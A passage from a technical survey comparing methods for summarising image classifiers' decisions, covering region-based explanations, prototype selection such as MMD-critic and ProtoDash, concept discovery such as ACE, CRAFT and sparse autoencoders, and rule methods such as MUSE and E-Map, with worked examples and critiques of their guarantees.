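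RI can use fewer regions because it checks only reference images. If the dog images form a crescent with no cat images in its hollow, one convex region can hold all the dogs and no cats, even though the network would classify points in the hollow as cats. The region is a good summary of how the network classifies real pictures if none of them fall in the hollow, but it would be misleading for altered or unusual pictures that fall there. Checking only reference images may be why 20 or 40 regions could cover nearly all the images in the VGG-19 tests and still agree closely with the network.

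A faithful summary of a current network on ordinary pictures may therefore need only a few convex regions per class, even if describing its decision regions exactly would take a huge number. One could test this by running RI at successive layers of a vision transformer, counting the regions needed to cover 99% of each class, and checking how well they agree with the network on unseen and altered pictures. Just before the final linear layer, one region per class is enough. RI would be most useful at a layer where the count is still small but the regions divide a class into groups that a person can recognise. Neither Lam and colleagues nor Tětková and colleagues tested whether such a layer exists.

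## Choosing prototype images directly

RI uses boundaries to find its examples. When the head is a single linear layer, one region contains a whole class, and the images closest to the one under study may show only one of the many kinds of dog in that class. A prototype method selects a few real images to represent all the others, without using boundaries. The published methods differ in what a prototype has to represent, and several don't use the network at all.

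We can compare them on seven images. Each has a feature map with a single number, which also serves as the image's name.

| Image | True class | Network's class | Parts with weight in the image's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | dog | dog | snout |
| 2 | dog | dog | snout |
| 3 | dog | dog | snout, lead |
| 6 | dog | cat | blanket |
| 7 | cat | cat | whiskers |
| 8 | cat | cat | whiskers |
| 12 | cat | cat | whiskers, blanket |

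The network mistakes dog 6 for a cat, apparently because it treats a blanket as evidence for cats. Only one of the methods below uses the last column.

### Covering a class with balls

Bien and Tibshirani (2011), in *Prototype selection for interpretable classification*, put a ball of fixed radius around each prototype. The balls for dogs should cover many dogs and few other images, and there should be few of them. Bien and Tibshirani therefore minimise

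U + M + λP,

where U is the number of images that no ball of their own class covers, M counts how often a ball covers an image of another class, and P is the number of prototypes. They usually set λ to one divided by the number of images, so that P only breaks ties.

This splits into one NP-hard problem per class, a version of set cover that allows elements to be left uncovered for a penalty. One of their two algorithms solves a linear programme and rounds the result at random, which keeps the total to at most the minimum times a factor that grows with the logarithm of the class size. They prefer a simpler greedy algorithm, which repeatedly adds the prototype that lowers the total most and stops when none lowers it. It has no guarantee, but in their experience it does about as well.

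Suppose the radius is 1.5, so that a ball reaches images at distance 1. With the true classes, the algorithm first picks dog 2 as a prototype, which covers dogs 1, 2 and 3. It then picks cat 8, which covers cats 7 and 8. Cat 7 would be worse, because its ball would also cover dog 6. Cat 12 becomes a prototype that covers only itself. A ball around dog 6 would cover one dog and one cat, so the algorithm leaves dog 6 uncovered.

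RI solves a similar problem using the intersection of half-spaces instead of a union of balls. It must also exclude as many images from other classes as it can, however many dogs this leaves out, whereas Bien and Tibshirani weigh the two kinds of error against each other. They count a cat twice if two dog balls cover it, so the penalties for each ball add up. This avoids the overlapping penalties that make RI's problem so hard to approximate.

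Some older methods that Bien and Tibshirani describe are even closer to RI. The set covering machine of Marchand and Shawe-Taylor (2002) selects a few yes-or-no tests and joins them with "and" or "or", just as RI joins its boundaries with "and". Takigawa, Kudo and Nakamura (2009) selected convex sets to represent each class and called these sets prototypes.

Bien and Tibshirani tried their method on 7,291 handwritten digits from US postal codes, using a distance that allows for differences in stroke thickness and slant. They gave each of 2,007 test digits the class of its nearest prototype. The best version used 3,372 prototypes and misclassified 2.49% of the test digits, compared with 3.09% when every training image served as a prototype, a difference of about 12 digits. Bien and Tibshirani acknowledge that choosing the best version by its test error makes the result look better than it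 is.

The number of prototypes per class is more informative. The method kept 493 of the 1,194 zeros but only seven of the 1,005 ones, because people write ones much more uniformly. The full set of 3,372 prototypes is too many to look through, but the greedy algorithm puts the most useful ones first. The first prototype, a one, covered 986 ones and four other digits. After the first 458, each prototype covered only one new image.

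Bien and Tibshirani gave all the balls the same radius because one large ball could cover a uniform part of the space but would hide the variety inside it.

### Matching the whole data set

Kim, Khanna and Koyejo (2016), in *Examples Are Not Enough, Learn to Criticize! Criticism for Interpretability*, select prototypes that together resemble a small copy of the data set. Their method, MMD-critic, needs no classes, only a measure of similarity between images, called a kernel. It compares the prototypes with the data using the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

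MMD² = A − 2B + C,

where A is the average similarity between two images in the data, B is the average between an image and a prototype, and C is the average between two prototypes. Each average includes pairs in which an image meets itself. B rewards prototypes in crowded areas, and C penalises prototypes that resemble each other. A greedy algorithm adds the prototype that gives the lowest MMD.

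Suppose the similarity between any two of the seven images is 1 at distance 0, 0.5 at distance 1 and 0 at distance 2 or more. MMD-critic then chooses 2 and 7, the middle images of the two groups of three. Their MMD² is 0.15, compared with 0.22 for 2 and 8. The group around 7 contains a dog and two cats, but MMD-critic isn't given this information.

MMD-critic also selects criticisms, which are images that the prototypes represent badly. For each remaining image, it subtracts the image's average similarity to the prototypes from its average similarity to all the images. For image 12 this gives 1/7 − 0, or 0.14, while the other four score −0.04. Image 12 has the largest difference in either direction, so it becomes the criticism. The software version documented in DEEL's *MMDCritic* adds a regularisation term to this score, which helps keep the criticisms from being alike.

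Kim and colleagues report that prototypes and criticisms helped people in a pilot study, and that a nearest-prototype classifier was competitive with other methods. Both results are about understanding a data set, so they don't show that the examples explain a trained network.

The greedy step has a guarantee only under a strict condition. Suppose each of the n images has a similarity of 1 with itself. As Gao (2017) explained in a talk on the paper, the objective is submodular, and never falls as the selection grows, if the similarity between any two different images is at least 0 and at most

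1/(n³ + 2n² − 2n − 3).

For seven images, this limit is 1/424, far below the 0.5 in the example. For 5,000 images, it is about 8 × 10⁻¹². At that level every image is practically unrelated to every other, so a prototype represents only itself. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so greedy selection may work well without it.

Even when the condition holds, the guarantee is of little use for a short summary. MMD-critic maximises 2B − C, and an empty selection scores 0. If different images have no similarity, s prototypes chosen from n images score 2/n − 1/s. From the second prototype onward, the gains shrink (1/2, then 1/6, then 1/12), as submodularity requires. But the first prototype lowers the score, and the total becomes positive only when s exceeds half the number of images. The claim can therefore hold only among selections that already contain a prototype.

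*Performance analysis of greedy algorithms for minimising a Maximum Mean Discrepancy* (2021) shows that, with suitable step sizes, the MMD falls in inverse proportion to the number of selected points. This result describes how quickly a summary improves as points are added, but doesn't compare it with the best summary of the same length.

### Giving prototypes different weights

If MMD-critic picks a third prototype from the seven images, it picks 12. That image then counts for a third of the summary, although it is only one image in seven. Gurumoorthy, Dhurandhar and Cecchi (2017), in *ProtoDash*, solve this by giving each prototype its own weight. The value of a selection L is

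f(L) = max over w ≥ 0 of Σ wⱼμⱼ − ½ Σ Σ wᵢwⱼk(i, j),

where the sums run over the prototypes in L, μⱼ is the average similarity between prototype j and all the images, and k(i, j) is the similarity between two prototypes.

At each step, ProtoDash adds the image whose μⱼ most exceeds its weighted similarity to the prototypes already chosen, then recomputes all the weights. From the seven images, it picks 2, 7 and 12, with weights of 0.29, 0.29 and 0.14.

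ProtoDash works with any positive definite kernel, however similar the images are, but f is no longer submodular. Gurumoorthy and colleagues prove that f is weakly submodular. This means that if we add each of several images separately to the same selection, the gains in f sum to at least γ times the gain from adding them all together, for some γ above 0. For a submodular function, γ is at least 1.

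A slower algorithm, which tries every candidate and computes f each time, is guaranteed to reach at least 1 − e^(−γ) of the best possible value. For ProtoDash the guarantee is 1 − e^(−3cγ/4C), where c and C depend on the smallest and largest eigenvalues of the similarity table for small groups of images. If γ is 0.5 and c is a third of C, the two guarantees are 39% and 12%. Near-duplicates in the pool push c towards zero, which weakens ProtoDash's guarantee. In their experiments, however, Gurumoorthy and colleagues found the two algorithms' results virtually indistinguishable.

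ProtoDash can also select images from one set to represent another. As the researchers increased the share of one digit in a set of handwritten digits, ProtoDash selected more examples of that digit from an unchanged pool and gave them more weight. Someone studying a classifier could use this to find training images that represent its mistakes or the contents of one of RI's regions.

*SPOT* replaces MMD with optimal transport, which measures how well one distribution can be moved onto another. If the prototypes' weights are not fixed in advance, each image is assigned to its most similar prototype, and the value of a selection is the sum of these similarities. A new prototype adds value only for images that are more similar to it than to their current best match, which is less likely in a larger selection. The objective is therefore submodular for any non-negative similarity, without the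 strict condition that MMD-critic requires.

### Covering the features that explanations use

SP-LIME, the selection method from the 2016 LIME paper, starts from explanations of the network's predictions. Let Wᵢⱼ be the size of feature j's weight in the explanation of input i, ignoring its sign. Ribeiro and colleagues give each feature an importance Iⱼ, which for text is the square root of its total weight over all the inputs. The value of a selection V is then

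c(V) = the sum of Iⱼ over all features j with Wᵢⱼ > 0 for at least one i in V.

If every weight in the table of seven images is 1, "snout" and "whiskers" each have an importance of √3, or 1.73, because each occurs three times. "Blanket" has an importance of 1.41 and "lead" has 1. The greedy algorithm picks image 12 first because it covers "whiskers" and "blanket", which have a total importance of 3.15. Image 3 then adds "snout" and "lead", for another 2.73, and the two images cover every feature.

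This selection points to the blanket, which explains why the network got dog 6 wrong, and neither of MMD-critic's prototypes does. But a patch in one photograph has no obvious counterpart in another, whereas a word is the same feature in every document. The table assumes the patches have already been matched, and gives matching patches the same name. For real photographs, a program would have to match them, which Ribeiro and colleagues left to future work.

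SP-LIME's objective is submodular, never decreases as items are added, and is 0 for an empty selection. Nemhauser, Wolsey and Fisher proved in 1978 that, for any such function, greedily choosing k items achieves at least 1 − 1/e of the best value possible with k items.

1. Let g be the gap between the current value and the value of the best k items.
2. Adding all of those k items to the current selection would close the gap.
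3. Because of diminishing returns, their individual gains add up to at least g, so at least one of them gains g/k or more.
4. The greedy algorithm picks an item that is at least as good, so each step leaves at most 1 − 1/k of the gap.

After k steps, at most (1 − 1/k)^k of the original gap remains, which is always less than 1/e, or about 37%. The algorithm achieves at least 75% of the best value for two items and at least 65.6% for eight. Gao notes that, unless P = NP, no fast algorithm can guarantee a better share than 1 − 1/e in general. The guarantee applies only to how much explanation weight the selected examples cover, so if LIME's explanations are wrong, the examples will cover the wrong features.

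### Eight examples of what training rewarded

*Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives* (Chen, Koyejo and Guestrin, 2026) uses the same guarantee to explain how a language model changes as it learns to give responses that earn a high reward. Its system, Obj-Disco, describes in words what the reward encourages, such as longer responses, and illustrates each description with eight examples. Each example is a prompt with the model's responses to it at successive points in training.

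Obj-Disco draws 100 prompts at random, sorts the examples into eight groups by meaning, and maximises

F(E) = ½ Σ fid(ξ) + ½ Σ √nⱼ,

where the first sum runs over the selected examples ξ and nⱼ is the number selected from group j. The fidelity fid(ξ) is e^(−d), where d is the sum of the squared differences between the example's scores and the average trend. The square root produces diminishing returns. The first example from a group adds 1 to the second sum, the second adds 0.41 and the third adds 0.32.

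The formula weights variety heavily. Suppose the average score rises from 0.2 to 0.5 to 0.8 in training. One example, with scores of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, has a fidelity of 0.98, while another, which falls from 0.8 to 0.5 to 0.2, has 0.49. If the selection already includes one example from the first one's group and none from the second's, adding the first raises F by 0.70 and adding the second raises it by 0.74, so the greedy algorithm would choose the second, which contradicts the trend. A smaller weight on variety would prevent this.

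Chen and colleagues tested the selection with 20 people, who saw four examples and picked the matching description from four options. They were right 39.9% of the time with Obj-Disco's examples and 25.5% with random ones. Guessing would give 25%. Careful selection helped, but people still chose the wrong description about 60% of the time. The comparison also does not separate the effect of fidelity from that of variety.

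Some researchers apply similar methods to parts of a single image. *Less is More* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2025) ranks an image's regions by how much they support a prediction, and explicitly does not assume submodularity. Two regions together may raise the score by more than the sum of their separate effects, and a distracting region may lower it. The same could happen when choosing example images by their effect on a network's output, and the guarantee would then no longer apply.

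### Do prototypes reflect how the network decides?

The methods make the following choices from the seven images.

| Method | What it uses from the network | Selected images |
|---|---|---|
| Balls, with true classes | features | dog 2; cats 8 and 12 |
| Balls, with the network's classes | features and predictions | dog 2; cats 7 and 12 |
| MMD-critic | features | 2 and 7, with 12 as a criticism |
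| ProtoDash | features | 2, 7 and 12, with weights |
| SP-LIME | explanations of its predictions | 12 and 3 |

Lam and colleagues' criticism is that prototypes depend little on how a model decides. We can test this by replacing the network and checking whether the prototypes change. The criticism is correct for Bien and Tibshirani's method if it uses true classes and distances between pixels, because the prototypes will be the same for an excellent network and an untrained one. It is also correct for MMD-critic and ProtoDash if their kernel compares pixels, because neither method then uses the network.

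Using the network's features and predicted classes partly answers it. In the second row of the table, image 6 counts as a cat, so the cat prototype moves from 8 to 7 and its ball covers 6, 7 and 8. The prototypes now describe the network's classes, including its mistake on image 6. Bien and Tibshirani's method needs only a class for each image and a table of distances, so no new algorithm is required.

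However, ordinary distances in feature space treat all features as equally important. If one feature measures background brightness, which the head doesn't use, images of dogs in bright and dark scenes will be far apart and need separate prototypes. RI's distance, which compares how images lie relative to the selected boundaries, would largely avoid this. Bien and Tibshirani's method accepts any measure of dissimilarity, so it could use RI's distance.

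Prototypes also don't show where the network changes its prediction. In the example, the boundary could be anywhere between 3 and 6 and all seven images would keep their classes, so the prototypes in the second row would stay the same.

A summary can also match a network's predictions without reflecting the network's reasons. If we give each image the class of its nearest prototype, the first two rows both match the network on all seven images, including its mistake on dog 6, even though the first row's prototypes come from the true classes.

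### Examples from both sides of the boundary

Images from the middle of a class show what is typical of it but not where its boundary lies. Bien and Tibshirani note that older methods for shrinking a training set to speed up classification tend to keep images close to the boundary instead.

Blachnik, Kordos and Dąbrowski (2025), in *Prototype-pairs Decomposition for Extracting Simple and Meaningful Rules*, pair prototypes from opposite classes. They divide each of two classes into ten clusters and use the cluster centres as prototypes. Their algorithm then assigns each training example to the pair made up of its nearest prototype from each class. It drops pairs with too few examples or too uneven a mix of classes and reassigns their examples. It then trains a small decision tree on each remaining pair's examples. The tree classifies an example through a short series of yes-or-no questions.

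They compared these small trees with one large tree on six data sets. Each leaf corresponds to one rule. The last column gives the average number of leaves per region times the number of regions.

| Data set | Accuracy, one tree | Accuracy, pairs | Leaves, one tree | Leaves per region | Leaves in all regions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codrna | 95.48% | 95.05% | 882 | 15.18 | 501 |
| Electricity | 83.77% | 83.67% | 550 | 26.20 | 655 |
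| Covtype | 81.25% | 81.23% | 691 | 26.83 | 322 |
| Banana | 88.77% | 88.75% | 237 | 7.33 | 44 |
| Ring | 85.07% | 84.31% | 185 | 23.71 | 332 |
| Twonorm | 84.61% | 83.31% | 344 | 25.70 | 257 |

The accuracy is nearly the same, and someone who wants to understand a single prediction has far fewer rules to read. But on Electricity and Ring, the small trees have more leaves in total than the large one, so the pairs don't always shorten the description of the whole classifier.

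Blachnik and colleagues call their study preliminary. They used tables with at most 54 columns and the true classes, so they explained data and not a neural network. Their prototypes are cluster centres, which may be far from the boundary. If the method used the network's classes, the seven images would give the pair 2 and 7. Images 3 and 6 are the closest two with different predictions, and they locate the boundary much more precisely.

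Generated images can come even closer to a chosen point in a network's feature space. In *Linking in Style*, Wehrheim, Osuna-Vargas and Kaschube (2024) studied a ResNet-50, whose final linear layer receives 2,048 numbers for each picture. These numbers define the picture's point in the ResNet's feature space. To generate pictures, they used StyleGAN-XL, a network that turns a list of numbers, the style code, into a picture of a chosen kind of object. They generated 5,000 pictures for each class in the study and recorded the ResNet's 2,048 numbers for each picture. They then fitted a linear regression to predict the style code from those numbers. One can therefore change the 2,048 numbers and generate a picture to match.

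To turn a pug into a Chihuahua, an optimiser changes the 2,048 numbers to raise the Chihuahua score and lower the pug score while keeping the predicted style code similar. It stops when the ResNet classifies the generated picture as a Chihuahua, or after 2,000 steps. The pictures just before and just after the change of class looked the same, although the predicted probability changed abruptly. Differences became visible only over a longer stretch of the path, as the ears grew steadily larger.

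Two pictures on either side of the boundary therefore show where the network's decision changes but not why, much like the nearest boundary points that Paiton and colleagues found. A sequence of images from a typical pug to a typical Chihuahua is easier to interpret, and prototypes could be its two ends.

Such a sequence also depends on the generator. If StyleGAN-XL has learned that dogs with large ears tend to have lighter fur, changing one may also change the other, whether or not the ResNet uses both features. Wehrheim and colleagues analysed only generated images, and their method does not yet work for vision transformers.

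## Summaries by discovered concepts and by rules

RI and the prototype methods show whole images, so the reader has to work out what those images have in common. Two other kinds of summary are meant to make this explicit. Concept methods show a recurring part or texture, such as a snout, while rule methods give conditions on named features, such as an age of 50 or over.

### Cutting a class into segments

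Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*, introduced ACE, which explains one class of a trained classifier at a time. They tried it on 100 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, using the convolutional network Inception-V3.

1. It takes 50 images of the class and cuts each one three times, into 15, 50 and 80 segments of similar pixels. The coarse segments are meant to capture objects, and the finer ones parts and textures. This gives 7,250 segments.
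2. It resizes each segment to the network's input size, fills the empty space with grey, and records the activations at a late layer.
3. It groups the segments into 25 clusters with k-means.
4. It keeps the 40 segments nearest each cluster's centre and drops the others as outliers. It also drops rare clusters, such as patches of grass that all come from one picture.
5. It scores the influence of each remaining cluster, or concept, on the class.

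The score in step 5 comes from an older method called TCAV. A concept corresponds to a direction in the space of activations, and its TCAV score is the share of the class's images whose class score rises when their activations move in that direction. If the class score rises for 45 of 50 images, the TCAV score is 0.9. The TCAV score doesn't depend on how much the class score rises, so a concept that raises it slightly for every image gets 1. If a single linear layer follows the chosen layer, moving in the concept's direction changes the class score equally for every image, so the TCAV score can only be 0 or 1.

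Ghorbani and colleagues asked 30 people to find the odd one out among six images. They succeeded 99% of the time with ACE's concepts and 97% with hand-labelled ones. In a second test, an average of 56% of participants described a concept with the same word or a synonym. The network's predictions also depended on the concepts. When the researchers removed the five most important ones from 1,000 new images, the network misclassified more than 80% of those it had classified correctly.

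ACE can reveal what a network has learned by accident. The most important concept for basketball was the players' jerseys, ahead of the ball, and 48 of the 50 training images that the researchers inspected contained a jersey. The researchers also pasted segments from each class's top four concepts at random positions on a blank image. For 20 classes, the network classified more than 80% of these images correctly, so its predictions depended little on how the parts were arranged.

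### Why the concepts change from run to run

The result of k-means depends on its random starting point. Suppose four segments show a brown ear, a brown tail, a white ear and a white tail, and each has two activation values. Ears and tails differ by 4 in the first value, and brown and white differ by 3 in the second. With two clusters, k-means may stop at "ears" and "tails" or at "brown" and "white", because in both groupings every segment is nearer to its own cluster's centre than to the other centre. The first grouping fits better, with a total squared distance of 9 against 16, but a single run may not find it.

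Running k-means several times and keeping the best result would reduce this variation, but the segments vary too. If a cut follows the edge of an ear in one picture and runs through the ear in another, the two segments may end up in different clusters, or ACE may discard one as an outlier. The results also depend on the user's settings. The interactive tool described in *ConceptExplainer* (2022), which is built on ACE, uses an earlier layer and ten clusters by default. ACE can also split what a person would see as one concept. Ghorbani and colleagues found separate concepts for wavy, calm and shiny sea, all with similarly high scores.

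Lam and colleagues attribute ACE's inconsistent explanations of similar pictures to segmentation and clustering, but they give only one example. In their masking test, ACE's average drop had a standard deviation of at most 2.13 points over five runs, so the explanations were about equally good each time, although the concepts behind them may have differed. Researchers still use ACE. *FastCAV* (2025) calculates a concept's direction faster but doesn't change the segmentation or clustering.

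### Splitting activations into ingredients

Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022), in *CRAFT*, replaced both segmentation and clustering. CRAFT starts with images that the network assigns to a class, whatever their true labels, and takes rectangular crops from them. Many networks see crops during training, so this avoids the unfamiliar grey padding. CRAFT then arranges the crops' activations in a table A, with one row per crop and one column per channel, and looks for two smaller tables U and W that

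minimise ½‖A − UWᵀ‖², subject to U ≥ 0 and W ≥ 0,

where the double bars stand for the square root of the sum of squared entries. Each column of W is a concept, and each row of U gives the amounts of the concepts in one crop. This is non-negative matrix factorisation. In the following example, the snout concept is (2, 1, 0) and the grass concept is (0, 1, 3).

| Crop | Channel 1 | Channel 2 | Channel 3 | Amount of snout | Amount of grass |
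|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 6 | 1 | 2 |

k-means would have to put crop 3 in a single cluster, although it contains both concepts. Factorisation does not remove the dependence on the starting point, however. The problem is NP-hard, and the usual algorithm improves U and W in turn until it reaches a local minimum. Fel and colleagues also note that the solution is generally not unique.

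If a concept is hard to understand, CRAFT takes the 10% of crops where the concept is strongest and factorises their activations again at an earlier layer. In a test with 37 lay people, this raised the share who picked the odd one out of five crops from 61% to 67%. With 36 machine-learning experts, the rise from 70% to 75% was not significant.

To measure importance, CRAFT multiplies the amounts of the concepts by random numbers between 0 and 1, rebuilds the activations and runs the rest of the network. A concept's importance, called its total Sobol index, is

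(average variance of the output when only this concept's multiplier varies) / (variance when all the multipliers vary).

If the class score is 4m₁ + 2m₂, where m₁ and m₂ are the multipliers, the concepts' Sobol indices are 0.8 and 0.2. If the score is m₁m₂, both indices are 4/7, and they add up to more than 1 because each includes the interaction between the two concepts. Unlike TCAV, the Sobol index depends on how much the score changes. Over more than 100,000 images, removing concepts in order of Sobol index lowered the network's scores faster than removing them in order of TCAV score.

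Fel and colleagues also tested whether the concepts help people predict what a network will do. Participants studied images with the network's predictions and an explanation, then predicted which class the network would give new images. The table gives their accuracy divided by the accuracy of people who saw no explanation.

| Explanation | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Red fox or kit fox |
|---|---|---|---|
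| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| ACE | 1.15 | 1.05 | 0.78 |
| CRAFT, concepts only | 1.38 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| CRAFT, concepts and heat maps | 1.53 | 1.15 | 0.87 |

The gain on huskies and wolves is large, from 62% to 94% correct, in a task where people have to discover a classifier's bias. CRAFT's lead on leaves is slight, since the best heat-map methods scored 1.13. On foxes, people were right only 52% of the time with CRAFT's concepts, compared with 60% without any explanation. Concepts can evidently mislead people when the classes look alike, as the nearest images did with dog breeds in the study by Nguyen and colleagues.

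ICE used factorisation before CRAFT did. *Concept-based Explanations using Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors and Decision Tree* (2022) reports that ICE produced more interpretable and faithful explanations than ACE in human experiments.

### Dictionaries with thousands of features

A sparse autoencoder also rebuilds activations from ingredients, but its dictionary is much larger and usually serves all classes at once. An encoder, a small network, turns an activation vector x into a list of amounts z. Multiplying z by the dictionary D, which has one row per feature, gives an approximation of x. Training aims to

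minimise the average of ‖x − zD‖², while only a few entries of z differ from zero.

The TopK version enforces this by keeping only the k largest entries. If the encoder returns (0.9, 0.2, 0.1, 1.4) and k is 2, only 0.9 and 1.4 remain. Researchers then look at the images or patches where a feature is strongest and try to name what they share.

Two autoencoders trained on the same data from different random starts often learn different dictionaries. *Archetypal SAE* (2025) proposed addressing this in large vision models by keeping each dictionary entry close to a weighted average of fixed reference points, such as k-means centres. On pictures of rabbits, the method separated ears, face, body and paws more clearly than a standard TopK autoencoder.

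Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, traced the reported stability instead to how the runs were initialised. Both archetypal runs began with the same k-means centres as their dictionary, so the dictionaries were identical before training. They repeated the rabbit experiment on patches from DINOv2, a vision transformer trained without labels, then paired the features of two runs and averaged the cosine distance between them. This distance is 0 when two features point in the same direction and 1 when they are at right angles.

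| Autoencoder | Distance between two runs | Share of variance rebuilt |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, random starts | 0.433 | 57.3% |
| Archetypal, shared start | 0.243 | 54.2% |
| Standard, same shared start | 0.068 | 57.0% |

A standard autoencoder with the shared start was the most stable of the three, so the archetypal constraint made the runs less alike. The low figure of 0.068 does not show that the features are right, because any procedure becomes repeatable if it always starts in the same place. Runs that start apart and converge would be better evidence. Brzozowski and Chung tracked this convergence only in a language model, where the distance fell to about 0.17 for standard autoencoders and 0.35 for archetypal ones. Their vision test covers one class of images and one set of hyperparameters.

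Cosine distance can also make dictionaries look too similar. The vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine similarity of 0.98. If we subtract their average, (10, 0), they point in opposite directions. For the DINOv2 centres, subtracting the average lowered the mean similarity from 0.298 to about zero. Brzozowski and Chung report that the archetypal paper describes such a correction but that its public code does not apply one.

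Stability matters because people can find a meaning in almost anything. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) found that many features in language models recurred from run to run, but that plausible explanations could arise even for those that did not. *Aligned Training* (2026), also by Brzozowski and Chung, ties the encoder more closely to the dictionary and reports better agreement between runs for two kinds of autoencoder.

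Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, checked features against concepts that people had marked in images. They matched groups of features to each concept, then changed one attribute of a picture and tested whether the matching features responded in the expected direction. They used DINOv2 and CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions. Larger dictionaries could make the response worse, so adding features may not make a summary easier to interpret. The test is easy to repeat because it needs no user study, but it does not measure whether the features help anyone predict a classifier's decisions.

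The dictionaries in the table missed more than 40% of the variation in the activations, which limits their faithfulness. The missing variation may or may not matter to a classifier. A feature may also be prominent in a layer without affecting the decision.

When a single linear layer follows, an amount zᵢ of feature dᵢ in a picture contributes zᵢ⟨w_dog − w_cat, dᵢ⟩ to the gap between the dog and cat scores. For example, an amount of 2 and an inner product of 0.5 add 1 to the gap. The part that the dictionary fails to rebuild leaves a remainder, whose size we can also compute. With two classes, RI would return the same region for every dog at this layer, but the contributions could still show that one dog's class depends on its snout and another's on its lead.

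### Rules chosen by submodular optimisation

Rules describe a region in words. Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues (2019), in *Faithful and Customizable Explanations of Black Box Models*, proposed MUSE, which needs only a table of data and the class the model gives each row. Its rules have two levels. An outer condition defines a group, such as patients who smoke and do not exercise, and inner rules give the model's decisions within that group, such as "if aged 50 or over, then depressed".

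MUSE uses frequent itemset mining to collect candidate conditions that hold for at least 1% of the rows. It then selects rules that maximise a weighted sum of five rewards:

- few conditions in total
- little overlap between the features in outer and inner conditions
- few rows to which several rules apply
- many rows to which at least one rule applies
- few disagreements with the model.

In the experiments, Lakkaraju and colleagues allowed at most 20 rules, seven conditions in any outer or inner part, and five different outer conditions. Adding a rule can lower the total, so MUSE uses a local search that can add, delete and exchange rules. This is an advantage over RI's greedy algorithm, which never removes a boundary.

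The paper claims that the search reaches at least about a fifth of the best possible value. The proof requires each limit to be a matroid constraint, which means that whenever one permitted selection is larger than another, some rule from the larger can be added to the smaller without breaking the limit. The limit on outer conditions does not have this property. For example, if the limit is five, a selection of five rules with five different outer conditions is permitted, and so is a selection of six rules that all share a sixth condition. Adding any of the six rules to the five would exceed the limit.

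Even with a corrected proof, the guarantee would be of little use. MUSE turns each penalty into a reward by subtracting it from a large constant. With 1,000 patients and 100 possible pairs of outer and inner conditions, an explanation with no rules gets the full 100,000 points for avoiding disagreements, while perfect coverage adds only 1,000. If the weights are equal, the empty explanation reaches at least 99% of the best value. In practice, Lakkaraju and colleagues avoid empty explanations by choosing weights that keep coverage at 95% or more on separate data.

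One test of MUSE used a five-layer network that predicts depression from the records of about 33,000 people. MUSE's explanations agreed with the network on about 80% of cases with an average of ten conditions per rule. To match that, the other methods needed at least 20. In a study with 33 participants, people answered 94.5% of questions about the rules correctly with MUSE, compared with 89.2% and 83.7% with two other rule methods, and they answered faster. Another eleven participants, who saw rules organised around the features in each question, answered 98.3% correctly and took half as long.

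These scores measure how well people read the rules. The researchers marked answers against the rules, so someone could get a perfect score and still be wrong about the network wherever its decisions differ from the rules.

### Boxes with similar local explanations

*Equi-explanation Maps* (Chowdhury, Rahimi and Allan, 2022) divides the feature space by the reasons for a decision instead of by the decision itself. Its algorithm, E-Map, starts with a box that spans the range of every feature. At each corner, it searches growing spheres for the nearest point where the class changes, then fits a linear model there and uses the model's weights as the corner's explanation. If the corners' explanations differ by more than a tolerance ε, E-Map halves the box along the feature with the largest difference and repeats these steps on both halves. Finally, it merges boxes with similar explanations and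 averages their weights by volume.

Suppose the weights for age and cholesterol are (0.8, 0.2) at both left corners of a square and (0.2, 0.8) at both right corners. If age increases from left to right, E-Map splits the square at the middle of the age range. Because E-Map checks only the corners, it will not split a box whose corners agree, however much the model's behaviour varies inside.

E-Map produced four regions for a heart disease classifier with three features. In one, covering ages 63 to 77 and cholesterol values of 126 to 284, age had the largest weight, 0.45. In another, for people aged 29 to 44 with higher cholesterol, the weight of age was 0.26.

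Chowdhury and colleagues compared E-Map with SP-LIME, its variant Guided-LIME, and SHAP, which assigns each feature a share of the prediction. Averaged over four classifiers, E-Map's agreement with the classifier on 500 random points was 86% for heart disease and 88% for diabetes, compared with 49% to 62% for the other methods. However, E-Map needed about five times as many numbers. Many of the random points may not resemble any real patient. E-Map's agreement also depended heavily on the classifier. With ε fixed at 0.6, agreement for heart disease was 97% for logistic regression, which has a flat boundary, and 56% for a support vector machine with a curved boundary.

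Ten students compared E-Map with MUSE. They predicted the classifier's decisions 8.5% better with MUSE, but identified the main features in a region 46% better with E-Map. The correct answers about the main features came from LIME, whose linear weights have the same form as E-Map's, which probably favoured E-Map. Only three of the ten found E-Map easier to understand. Chowdhury and colleagues conclude that people who want to know the main features should "unarguably" prefer E-Map, which is too strong a claim for a study of this size.

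### Why names matter

A MUSE rule is a region with flat sides, like RI's, but each side depends on a single feature. That makes the rule readable for a feature like age. But a condition on one pixel's brightness means nothing to a reader, and the same pixel may show an ear in one photograph and grass in the next.

Single-feature conditions are also inefficient for slanted boundaries. If a diagonal divides a square into two classes, a staircase of five boxes misclassifies about 5% of the area, and one of 20 boxes misclassifies about 1.25%. RI can use the diagonal itself. E-Map has a further problem, because a box with d features has 2^d corners. A box has 256 corners for the eight features in the diabetes data, but more than 10^231 for the 768 numbers that enter the last layer of a common vision transformer.

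Concepts could supply the missing names. Lakkaraju and colleagues suggest giving MUSE interpretable features extracted from images. If those features were the concept amounts from CRAFT, a rule might be "if there is a snout and no blanket, then dog". Such a rule would be only as reliable as the names people gave the concepts, and it would depend on concepts that change between runs.

### Comparing the four kinds of summary

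| | RI | Prototypes | Discovered concepts | Rules and boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the method selects | Pieces of the decision boundary and the images they enclose | Real images | Image segments, or directions in the space of activations | If-then rules, or boxes with linear weights |
| Access to the model | Feature maps, scores and gradients | None for some methods; features, predictions or explanations for others | Activations; ACE also needs gradients, and CRAFT reruns the later layers | Predictions |
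| Can the summary predict a class? | Yes, for images inside a region | Yes, by the nearest prototype | Not alone, but the network's later layers can classify rebuilt activations | Yes |
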